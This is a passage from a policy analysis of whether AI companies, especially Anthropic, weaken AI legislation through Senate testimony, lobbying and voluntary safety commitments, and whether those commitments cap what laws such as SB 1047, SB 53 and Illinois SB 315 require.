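Her figures may not support the word "overwhelmingly". In the text, ten of sixteen participants, or 63%, are industry representatives, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses. The industry's share of those 21 depends on who is counted as industry.

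| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| People whom Leach labels only as technology industry | 8 | 38% |
| Also people with a second label, such as academia | 11 | 52% |
| Also former industry employees or insiders | 13 | 62% |

The broadest count comes closest to the share given in the text, but it includes William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and testified to criticise it. Even the narrowest count, of eight witnesses, includes three who had little in common with a frontier developer. They ran small companies that make or detect synthetic media and appeared at a hearing on election deepfakes.

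Anthropic supplied one of the 21 witnesses. Technology companies were well represented, but one Anthropic witness could not have displaced many independent experts. Senators and their staff also choose the witnesses, so a company's presence partly reflects whom they already wanted to hear.

The imbalance is larger outside hearings. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites a count of lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, which was up 120% from a year earlier, and industry had hired 85% of them. Google, Microsoft and other companies also funded technical staff in congressional offices, according to reporting that the paper cites. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. That could mean that companies are weakening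 bills, or that people who understand the technology are removing provisions that would not work.

News coverage is similarly skewed. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,000 articles about AI in which none of the 25 most quoted people or organisations was from civil society.

In their own study, they searched 100 articles for 27 mechanisms of capture they had listed, from lobbying to bribery, and found 249 instances. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters reports from around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had assembled on regulation and capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of that collection but in only 3% of the Reuters articles, so the totals depend heavily on the choice of articles.

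The articles were also hard to classify. Two people read each one separately. Before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then agreed on a final list, dropping cases where either of them found the evidence too weak. The second most common category was companies breaking or reinterpreting existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, which has little to do with expert advice.

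One mechanism on the list, "ethics washing", matches the critics' worry. It means posing as a guardian of ethics or safety without meaningful action. But a count of news articles can't show whether such posing influenced any legislator. Birhane and colleagues write in the paper that they did not try to measure the extent of capture or the mechanisms' effect on regulation. In a summary for a wider audience, they are less guarded and call the industry's control of narrative and regulation a significant threat to the rule of law.

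### Who gets believed

Evidence on deference comes from 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. In seven of the interviews, experts named status as an important source of industry influence. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Only one expert mentioned the problem Wagner describes, overloading officials with information.

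The interviewer showed interviewees a table of possible channels and asked which mattered most, so the numbers partly reflect what was in the table. They also measure how many experts thought a channel was important, which is different from how much it changed a law. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured at that point.

Not all of their examples of status fit a lab known for safety. In one, executives promote "the builders" of AI as the true experts and say that builders aren't afraid of the technology because they understand it. Anthropic's executives are also builders, but they say they are afraid. If officials defer to builders, Anthropic's testimony takes away the other companies' argument that only outsiders worry.

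Another interviewee said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else, and that a critic who accepts those terms has mostly lost already. A British expert added that a technical debate can shut out groups with a stake in what is really a political question. This applies to Anthropic at least as much as to its competitors. A company that has tested whether its models can help with biological weapons has an advantage in a discussion of how to run such tests, but almost anyone can join a discussion of whether companies should be building such models at all.

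Leach looks for deference in the senators' words, and one of her comparisons is persuasive. At the first hearing, in May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI hoped to build tools to one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but admitted that its systems could not yet do so. In July the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's caveat.

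Another of her examples is weaker. She quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, then quotes Senator Cory Booker using "the same metaphor". But Booker spoke at the first hearing, four months before Dally spoke at the third, so senators may have brought some of these ideas with them. Also, the largest claim about AI's benefits in her paper comes from an academic, Stuart Russell, who put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

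### What businesses put in writing

Wagner's kind of capture should be easiest to see in public comments, which agencies have to consider. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Removing short comments, duplicates and unreadable files left 2,664. They then used a language model to find every source the commenters cited, after checking the method against more than 100 comments marked by hand.

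The results suggest the following number of citations in a comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations | Compared with a business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | 2.4 times |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.2 times |
| Trade group or coalition | 6.7 | 1.7 times |
| Business | 4.0 | |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times |

The differences among the top four groups could be due to chance, but businesses cited clearly fewer research articles than any of them. Universities cited about eight times as many as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone give industry control through information.

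That conclusion may be too reassuring, because the comparison holds the length of comments constant and leaves out extra attachments. Wagner's argument is about volume. If a company sent an agency 200 pages and a charity sent 10, the company could overwhelm the staff even with fewer citations per page. A developer's most valuable information may also have no citation, because nobody outside the company has published it.

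Trade groups often speak for the same businesses, and they cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. A company can therefore leave heavily sourced legal arguments to its association. Commenters outside industry also relied on their own evidence. Of the 779 commenters whose self-citations the researchers analysed, 38 accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. Ten of the 38 were businesses, 13 were civil society organisations and nine were universities.

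Tran and colleagues did not measure whether citations changed any rule, and the other research they summarise is mixed. Former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, but a study of 854 federal rules found that agencies usually cited comments without changing the binding text. In addition, comments go to agencies, while the fight over frontier AI has mostly been in legislatures, where no rule requires anyone to read what the public sends.

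### Hiring the independent experts

A company can weaken independent advice to lawmakers by hiring the people who would have given it. Critics point out that a safety researcher who joins Anthropic receives a salary and, usually, equity whose value depends on the company's success. Lawmakers then have one fewer disinterested expert to consult on model testing. A safety-branded lab may do more of this harm than other developers because it attracts people who would refuse to work for a less careful company.

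One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s and said that few credible leaders on AI policy were both unaffiliated with industry and unlikely to seek a job there after government service. Another recalled asking a small group of strong critics of corporate influence at an academic conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and said a large percentage had.

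Even researchers who stay at universities may depend on the companies. Large models need more computing power than most universities can afford, so academics often work with a developer to study them. Experts mentioned industry influence over academic research in ten of the 17 interviews. Birhane and colleagues describe scholars who draw high salaries from technology companies while publishing under a university's name. Leach classifies the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as both academic and industry, although Bengio appeared before the Senate as a professor. A lawmaker would find few experts with no connection to any company.

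But the argument assumes that these researchers would otherwise have stayed independent. Some would have joined OpenAI or Google, where they would have been no more independent and might have had less freedom to work on safety. Others learned what they know about frontier models by working at a company, and some of them later leave.

The Senate's last hearing in the series, in September 2024, heard from former insiders. Saunders had worked at OpenAI, Helen Toner had sat on its board, and Margaret Mitchell had worked on AI ethics at Google. They could describe the companies from the inside, which a professor could not. The Anthropic engineer who resigned in September 2026 and called for a pause is a more recent example.

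Former employees are less useful to lawmakers when they can't speak freely. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the requirement after the terms became public. When AI companies hire experts, lawmakers lose the most independent advice if those experts have to keep quiet after they leave. A legal right to speak to officials would reduce that loss without stopping anyone from taking a job.

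None of these studies reports how many experts Anthropic has hired, where they would otherwise have worked, or how many have since advised lawmakers. Wei and colleagues recruited knowledgeable people for 17 interviews without using anyone who worked for a developer, so some outside experts were available in early 2024, though the pool was small.

### July 2023: a company beside two academics

On July 25, 2023, Amodei testified to the Senate subcommittee beside Bengio, of the University of Montreal, and Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, who are among the best-known researchers in AI. In March, both academics had signed an open letter asking developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The hearing is hard to reconcile with the critics' argument, because the company asked for binding rules alongside the independent experts it was supposed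 to displace.

| | Amodei | Bengio | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on models | Safety tests that new models must pass before release, some by third parties and government security experts | Licences, duties to assess and reduce harm, and independent audits | Third-party testing and licences |
| Institutions and research | More funding for the science of measuring and testing AI | Flexible national and international rules, far more safety research, and secure laboratories to study defences against rogue AI | A national agency and an international coordinating body |
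| Other measures | Tighter control of the supply of chips and chip-making equipment, and better security for models | Legal liability, and restrictions on systems that pose unacceptable risks | A right to know when one is dealing with a machine, an automatic shutdown for systems that copy themselves or break into computers, and recalls of systems that break the rules |

Amodei and the two academics all wanted someone outside the company to check powerful models. Amodei's support strengthened the academics' position against that of other companies. Christina Montgomery of IBM had told the same senators in May to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Amodei's testimony showed them that at least one developer thought it could accept mandatory tests.

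The academics asked for more than Amodei did. Both supported licences, which would let a government decide who may develop powerful AI. Russell also wanted a new agency and urged the senators to go beyond the voluntary commitments that companies had made at the White House four days earlier. Amodei's list was narrower and included measures on chips that would mainly burden foreign competitors. A senator looking for the mildest proposal with a credible backer could have taken Amodei's and ignored the academics'. That would be dilution, even if Amodei never argued against licences.

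In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, Blumenthal and the senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published an outline for a law. It included the academics' stronger measures, which were licences, an independent oversight body and legal liability for AI companies, as well as the export controls that Amodei favoured. This suggests that Amodei's advice had not displaced the academics', although they were not solely responsible for the result, since Altman had also asked for a licensing agency in May. The outline never became law, but in September 2025 the same two senators introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to a government testing programme before deploying them.

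The pause that Bengio and Russell had backed did worse. Leach reports that Blumenthal told the hearing, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI development to a gold rush. She thinks he was repeating the industry's idea that AI is inevitable. But he didn't need Amodei's expert advice to reach that view, because he could see several companies racing, including Anthropic. If the company weakened the case for a pause, it probably did so more by joining the race than by anything it told the Senate.

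The critics have a better case for the years after the hearing. In 2024 Bengio and Russell publicly supported SB 1047 while Anthropic asked for changes to it, so lawmakers could no longer treat the company and the academics as allies. Amodei now says that the risks were too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for detailed rules. That is hard to reconcile with his request to the Senate in July 2023 for tests that models would have to pass before release. He did warn the senators that the science of testing was in its infancy, so he may have meant the tests as a goal for later. But a senator who remembered only the request would have expected Anthropic to favor stricter rules than it did over the next two years.

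The draft bill of October 2026 is weaker than Amodei's 2023 testimony in one important respect. He wanted models to pass tests before release, but the draft would make the government go to court to block a release. The company won attention for a stronger rule than the one it later drafted, which is the best support for Elmore's charge about credit.

Anthropic's testimony in 2025 was mainly about national security. In June, Jack Clark testified to the House committee on competition with China and argued for chip export controls and more government testing of models. In December, Logan Graham, who led the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, testified to two House subcommittees after the company disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to attack other organisations. No university researcher could have given that testimony, because Anthropic had found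 the attacks on its own systems. Still, a committee that mostly hears from the company about China and hackers may come to think AI safety means keeping American models ahead and out of the wrong hands.

### Warnings that run against interest

Defenders of company testimony reply that lawmakers need knowledge that only developers have. In 2023 Amodei based his warning about biological weapons on six months of work with outside specialists. He told the senators that models could already fill in some of the missing steps in making such a weapon, though unreliably, and might fill in all of them within two or three years. An academic without access to the models could have raised the same fear but could not have reported the results of that work.

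A warning may also be more persuasive when it comes from a company that stands to lose by it. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a decision-maker can learn a great deal from a biased adviser who unexpectedly recommends against that bias. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a company that prefers to reassure people would issue a warning 60% of the time if the model were dangerous and 5% of the time if it were not. After a warning from that company, the senator should put the chance of danger at 75%. A warning from a campaigner who would warn 95% of the time if the model were dangerous and 50% of the time if it were not should raise the senator's estimate only to 32%.

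Anthropic's warnings may not run against its interest, because they also advertise how powerful its models are, and strict rules might burden its rivals more than Anthropic. If the company would warn 40% of the time even when there was no danger, its warning should raise the senator's estimate only to 27%, making the campaigner's warning slightly stronger evidence. Senators may be misjudging both if they discount everything a campaigner says and believe everything Anthropic says.

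A company's credible warning about a danger is also weak evidence for the remedy it proposes. The company can be sincere and well informed about the danger and still prefer a law that leaves it more freedom, and a senator impressed by the warning may scrutinize the remedy too little. This halo effect, in which trust in a company's warning extends to its remedy, is the most plausible way for a reputation for caution to weaken a bill. Lawmakers can guard against this by listening to the company about the danger and asking people with no stake in the law how to address it.

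Lawmakers can also reduce their dependence on what companies choose to tell them. Interviewees complained to Wei and colleagues that developers withhold information about training data and share flattering examples of responsible use. A law can require disclosure, and a government body with enough money and skilled staff can test models itself. Wei and colleagues recommend building this expertise in government and civil society. In 2023, Amodei similarly asked the Senate for more public funding of the science of testing, which would make his own company's advice easier to check.

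## Whether company commitments become the most that law asks

On September 8, 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, California's transparency bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Supporters could take that as proof that the duties were workable, while critics could see an admission that the law would change little at the companies it covered.

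The critic's version is the commitment ceiling, in which companies' promises become the most that lawmakers ask.

### Ceiling, codification, floor and preemption

Codification means writing an existing voluntary practice into law. The practice acts as a ceiling only if lawmakers would otherwise have gone further. Suppose we score the strictness of rules from 0 to 10, companies have promised 4, and a legislature enacts 4. If it would have enacted 7 without the promise, the promise weakened the law by 3 points. If it would have enacted 2, because nobody could show that anything stricter was workable, the promise strengthened the law by 2 points. The statute would be the same in both cases, so its text can't show which effect the promise had.

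A floor is a level that later laws build on. If a second state copies the law at 4 and adds enough to reach 6, the first law was a floor, even if the first state could not have passed anything stronger.

Federal preemption is different because it limits what states may legally do. A state legislature that stops at 4 out of deference to companies could vote for 6 the next year, unless Congress had barred states from going beyond 4. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Trahan and Obernolte, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's November outline instead proposes what Broadband Breakfast calls "floor preemption", under which a federal law at 4 would displace a state law at 2 but leave one at 6 in place.

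A commitment would therefore do the most damage if Congress wrote it into law and overrode any stricter rules, because the commitment would then be a legal maximum and not just a standard that people deferred to out of habit.

The ceiling argument has three premises.

1. Lawmakers take companies' published commitments as their reference point.
2. They treat demands above that point as unworkable.
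3. Without the commitments, they would have asked for more.

### How safety practices can steer a law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, give the fullest account of how the first two premises could come true. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described two ways to reduce the burden of a law, which are to avoid it, as file-sharing networks tried to do with copyright law, or to change it, mainly by lobbying. They argue that technical safety practices can also change law, by directing regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land so that a larger fire has nothing left to burn there.

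Yew and Judge's main example is the evaluation, a test of what a model can do. Frontier safety frameworks rely on evaluations through if-then commitments, in which a company promises to apply certain safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Yew and Judge describe a loop that keeps these commitments voluntary.

1. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous.
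2. They also say that the science of testing is young, so a detailed law would be premature.
3. Governments, universities and company-backed funds invest in the science.
4. The research makes the tests look more authoritative, which strengthens the case for relying on the companies' own frameworks.

Amodei made the second step's argument in 2024, during the debate over California's SB 1047, when he wrote that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023. Yew and Judge add that the British government's testing institute, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported, often does not publish its results or say whether a company acted on them. A government body can therefore make private testing look more trustworthy while giving the public little to check.

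The two claims about testing are still compatible, because a test may be good enough to justify caution inside a company but too unreliable to decide whether a court should fine it. Yew and Judge say that a practice can both protect people and deflect regulation, and they do not argue that the practices fail to protect people.

They also have little evidence that the loop has changed a particular law. In their clearest case of a company getting the text it wanted, Google asked the EU to leave open-source software outside the AI Act, and the final Act exempts much of it. But Google defended the request mostly on innovation grounds, and it had nothing to do with a safety commitment.

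The argument that the science is too immature for strict rules also becomes less useful to a company as the science matures. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the risks were now clear enough for "more serious and binding regulation". But by then the argument had helped justify two years of lighter rules, during which AI models improved enormously.

### What the laws require

The table relies mainly on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine bills, codes and company proposals by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It sets four American bills and the EU's code of practice beside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. "Equal", "above" and "below" show how each duty compares with what the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had generally promised or were already doing when lawmakers wrote the text. These judgements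 are rough, and they don't account for the fact that an authority can enforce a statute, unlike a promise.

| Duty | Anthropic's policy | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code of practice | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, since 2023 | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Assess and reduce catastrophic risks | Yes | Above: legal duty of reasonable care | Equal | Equal | Above: adds risks to society, such as mass manipulation | Equal |
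| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Promised until February 2026 | Above: also requires the ability to shut a model down | Below: no general duty | Below: no general duty | Equal | Below: no general duty |
| Let outsiders check | Yearly review of procedures, promised from October 2024 | Above: yearly audit | Below: say whether outsiders were used | Below: say whether outsiders were used | Above: outside tests, with exceptions | Above: yearly audit |
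| Report serious incidents to an authority | No fixed deadline | Above: 72 hours | Above: 15 days | Above: 72 hours | Above: 2 to 15 days | Above: 72 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | Internal channel | Above | Above | Below: removed from the bill | Above, mostly through another EU law | Above |

The Illinois deadline is uncertain. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives 72 hours, while CSIS, whose analysis ends in June, gives 15 days. Either deadline would require more than companies had promised.

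SB 53 matches existing practice on two duties, exceeds it on two and falls short of it on two, so existing practice is not a strict ceiling on what the law requires. Incident reporting is the clearest example of the law going further, because no leading developer had promised to report incidents to a state authority by a deadline, yet all five texts include such a deadline.

The duties marked "below" are also evidence against the critics' argument. Since October 2024 Anthropic had promised to have outsiders review, about once a year, whether it followed its own procedures. The California legislature added a duty to hire outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote. New York's bill also began with such a duty and lost it after fierce opposition. If Anthropic's promises had set the limit, both duties should have survived. Lawmakers required less than Anthropic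 had promised, probably because other companies objected.

CSIS reports that the strictest bills failed while more modest ones that resemble industry practice became law, which fits the idea that company commitments become the most that law requires. No later American bill in its comparison includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement. But CSIS attributes the resemblance to coevolution, with the same companies, academics and campaigners influencing many of the texts at about the same time. Bengio, for example, backed SB 1047 and then led the group that drafted the EU code's measures on technical risk.

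Lawmakers also drew on sources other than AI companies. The threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in most of the state bills comes from Biden's 2023 executive order. The state laws and the EU code all cover protection of model weights in some form, but the transparency law that Anthropic proposed in July 2025 did not. Legislators who treated that proposal as an upper limit would have left out weight protection.

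A law that requires only what the leading companies already do can still be demanding for the others. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, in which only three of seven developers reported substantial testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. A law requiring such testing would mean a real change for the other four.

### The fight over SB 1047

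SB 1047 is the best-documented case of Anthropic asking lawmakers to require less. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill in February 2024. In July, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if he amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies mainly for causing a catastrophe, instead of policing their precautions beforehand, and it opposed creating a new state agency for frontier models. It also proposed that the quality of a company's safety plan count toward whether the company had taken reasonable care.

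Wiener accepted much of this in August and said he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry.

| | Before the August amendments | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent it |
| Civil penalties | Available before any harm | Only after harm, or if there was an imminent threat to public safety |
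| Oversight body | A new Frontier Model Division | A board within an existing agency |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties |

Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI risk, has accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken the bill while benefiting from its reputation as the company that wants regulation. The amendments support his claim about the lobbying, because a state that must wait for harm or an imminent threat before seeking penalties has much less power over a developer with poor precautions.

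Anthropic's defenders reply that it was trying to get a workable bill that could pass. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did senior Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. After the amendments, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, a more supportive response than any of those three companies gave. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was more supportive than Anthropic, saying that California should probably pass the bill.

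Anthropic's requests resemble the second premise of the ceiling argument. Anthropic considered precautions that the state would enforce in advance too prescriptive, and preferred a law built around safety plans that companies wrote themselves, as it was already doing. But the amended bill still required far more than existing commitments did. It kept the yearly audit, the shutdown requirement and duties for the operators of large computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

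Newsom vetoed the amended bill in September. He wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He did not object that the bill went beyond what companies had promised. Governors also veto bills for political reasons they don't state, but industry opposition is enough to explain any that Newsom had.

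The amendments probably made no difference to what became law in 2024, because Governor Newsom vetoed the weaker bill and would almost certainly have vetoed the stronger one. Anthropic may have done more harm by being lukewarm about the bill. It called the amended version "substantially improved" but said it was not certain the benefits outweighed the costs, so Newsom could veto the bill without contradicting the developer best known for safety. An unqualified endorsement might have made that harder, though one company probably could not have outweighed all the others.

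The veto shaped the next bill. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasised transparency. Wiener built SB 53 around it. Anthropic welcomed the new bill's disclosure requirements and criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. For future improvements, it asked for more detail about companies' tests, a threshold that would not miss powerful models, and regulators who could update the rules, but not for the return of outside evaluators. SB 53 was therefore weaker than SB 1047 partly because of Anthropic's preferences but more because of the governor's, and no company's commitments had weakened in between.

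### When a company rewrites the framework it must follow

SB 53 requires each large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, but leaves most of the content to the developer. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains any important change within 30 days.

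*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes purely voluntary frameworks because they let companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. SB 53 requires companies to follow their definition but still lets them write it.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to pause training any model that reaches a certain level of ability until better safeguards are ready. If it keeps training such a model without those safeguards, it breaks the law. But if it first removes the promise and publishes the new framework with its reasons, it can probably continue legally.

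Anthropic withdrew a promise of this kind less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Under Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

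The pause may never have been a legal duty. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* presented a framework written for SB 53, and the company kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. A developer can therefore keep its ambitious promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another. A company that could be fined for breaking any promise in its framework has a reason to promise less. A separate document lets it aim higher without that risk, though critics may see the separation as evasion.

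When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that without the law, companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" to compete. The law makes it harder to cut back on disclosure, but it did not stop Anthropic from cutting back on a safety promise five months after the law passed, for a reason that involved competition.

If a law takes its substance from companies' own frameworks, companies can lower the standard it enforces by revising those frameworks, without any vote. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that when one developer weakens its standards, its competitors have a market incentive to follow.

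Legislators can prevent this by putting minimum standards in the law or by letting a regulator set them. The EU has partly done so. The AI Act imposes four broad duties on developers of the most powerful models, and the code of practice describes in some detail how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties also bind companies that don't sign. A developer that removed a commitment to pause from its framework would still have to satisfy the EU that its model's risks were acceptable.

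### Illinois goes further

Illinois provides the strongest evidence that company commitments need not remain the most that law asks. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Its sponsors modelled it on the California and New York laws, then added the duty that both states had dropped, which requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) labels the bill broadly bipartisan and notes that it also covers auditors' access to information and the publication of results. Audits begin in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

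Within a year of California passing SB 53, two other states had used it as a reference for their own bills. New York weakened its final text to bring it closer to SB 53, for instance by adopting the same test for which developers to cover. Illinois then treated SB 53 as a minimum to build on. In both cases, lawmakers seem to have paid more attention to another state's statute than to any company's policy.

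Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from disclosure to independent verification. This changes how companies prove compliance more than what they have to do. Auditors will check whether a company complies, but much of what it has to comply with is a framework it wrote itself. A company that removed a commitment to pause from its framework could pass an audit that a competitor with a more ambitious framework failed.

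The audit duty also went further beyond common practice than beyond Anthropic's own promises. Because Anthropic had already promised a yearly outside review, a critic could say that Illinois only caught up with the most careful company. The duty would still bind developers that had never made that promise. If the critic is right, Anthropic's commitment also helped to raise the legal standard in Illinois after failing to do so in California and New York.

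The difference between the states may have had more to do with federal politics than with the companies. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that opponents of regulation had spent a year blocking federal rules, which left states room to pass stronger ones. By the time Illinois acted, Anthropic had also restricted the release of Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability, which made the danger easier to explain to legislators.

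Lawmakers can also be stopped from requiring much of what companies already do, as happened in Utah. Doug Fiefia's bill would have required much of what SB 53 does, along with a child protection plan for popular chatbots. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If company commitments were the limit on what lawmakers could require, most of this bill should have been uncontroversial.

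### Anthropic asks for more than it had promised

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a federal law that went well beyond the company's earlier support for transparency. The law would require outside tests and create a power to block dangerous models. Developers would also have to publish summaries of their test results and protect model weights. Quartz (2026) reports that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and increase with repeated violations.

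The company also took this position to the states. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the transparency laws of 2025 an important start, but told WIRED in July, "We think that transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient safety measures." SB 53 had formalised the company's own practices, and the company was now telling legislators that those practices were not enough. This is hard to reconcile with the view that company commitments simply become the most that law asks.

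Anthropic wanted only the federal government, not the states, to be able to block a model, although Fernandez said the discussion was still evolving. One reasonable argument for this is that a model blocked in one state may remain available in another. But the president opposed strong AI laws, so the federal government was unlikely to get that power soon.

Amodei writes that the transparency rules in the earlier laws were "not enough" but "felt like all that was possible." If he is right, Anthropic limited its requests to what was politically possible. A critic would answer that a trusted company influences what seems possible. When the most safety-minded developer asks only for disclosure, a legislator who wants licences looks extreme. Both accounts could be true, and the public record would look nearly the same under either.

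The draft federal bill that Politico published in October revived the argument, but the concern was now that a company's proposals, rather than its existing commitments, might become the most that the law requires. Cimino said the draft turned the June proposal's ideas into legislative language and left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. In the post that quotes him, thezvi replied that circulating a bill means circulating what you are asking for, and worried that the draft could become an "anchor", a starting point that pulls later bargaining towards it.

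The draft was weaker than Anthropic's June proposal. Anthropic said then that Congress should not override state law without a federal law at least as strong as that proposal, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The draft would have overridden some state laws while requiring the government to go to court to block a model. If Congress had started from that draft and treated it as the strictest position a responsible company could accept, the draft could have become an upper limit on what the law required, and preemption would have bound the states to that limit.

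A draft used as a starting point can make a bill stronger or weaker, depending on the provision. In comments quoted by thezvi, Charlie Bullock preferred the draft's rules on auditors to those in the FRONTIER Act, though he thought the draft weaker in other respects. The draft would keep auditors employed continuously and give them clearer access to information. A committee that copied only the audit provisions would end up with a stronger bill.

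### Did the promises make law easier to pass?

Duties that leading developers already performed have passed most easily. All nine texts in the CSIS comparison include duties to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. Several bills included outside evaluation, which some companies used for some models, but only a few kept it. SB 1047 included a duty to be able to shut down every copy of a model, which no company had promised, and later texts dropped it.

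Supporters of voluntary commitments can say that lawmakers were able to require the first group of duties because companies had shown they were feasible. Critics can say that lawmakers were unwilling to go beyond what companies had volunteered. The pattern fits both explanations, since under either one, duties that companies had already adopted would pass and others would fail. The explanations differ only on what would have happened to the first group if no company had adopted those duties.

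Incident reporting and whistleblower protection suggest that lawmakers don't need an AI company to adopt a practice voluntarily before they require it. CSIS notes that governments already required some data breaches and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to be reported within 72 hours. Whistleblower laws have covered other industries for decades. These examples showed legislators that the duties were practical, and both appear in most of the AI texts even though developers had not promised much of either. A company's commitment is probably most useful for duties that have no equivalent outside AI, such as testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

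The framework duty is the legal requirement most likely to exist because of a company commitment. Before September 2023, nobody had published a detailed plan that tied a developer's safeguards to the results of such tests. Five months after Anthropic published one, SB 1047 proposed requiring every large developer to have a safety and security protocol. The bill built on the companies' idea by adding liability, audits and a shutdown requirement, so the commitments were clearly not limiting what a legislator was prepared to ask at that stage.

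Critics can point to an earlier shift away from licences. In 2023 OpenAI called for licences for powerful models, and leading senators included them in their outline for a law. By 2025 the typical American proposal asked companies to publish frameworks. The frameworks may have offered lawmakers a comfortable alternative to licences, and if so, company commitments limited what lawmakers tried to require.

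The timing fits the idea that company commitments became the most that the law requires, but it also fits CSIS's explanation that American politics turned against AI regulation in general. By December 2026, Congress, where the licence proposal had been strongest, had passed neither a licensing law nor one based on company frameworks. If commitments had only limited what the law could require, Congress could still have required companies to do what they were already doing.

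## Which of these stories could be tested

A law can match a company's wishes even if the company did not influence it. Legislators may have reached the same view independently, or the company may have asked only for what it expected to get. Carpenter and Moss (2014) therefore argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that showing a rule serves an industry well is "deeply insufficient" as evidence of capture. They ask anyone who alleges capture to provide three things.

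1. An account of the public interest, specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

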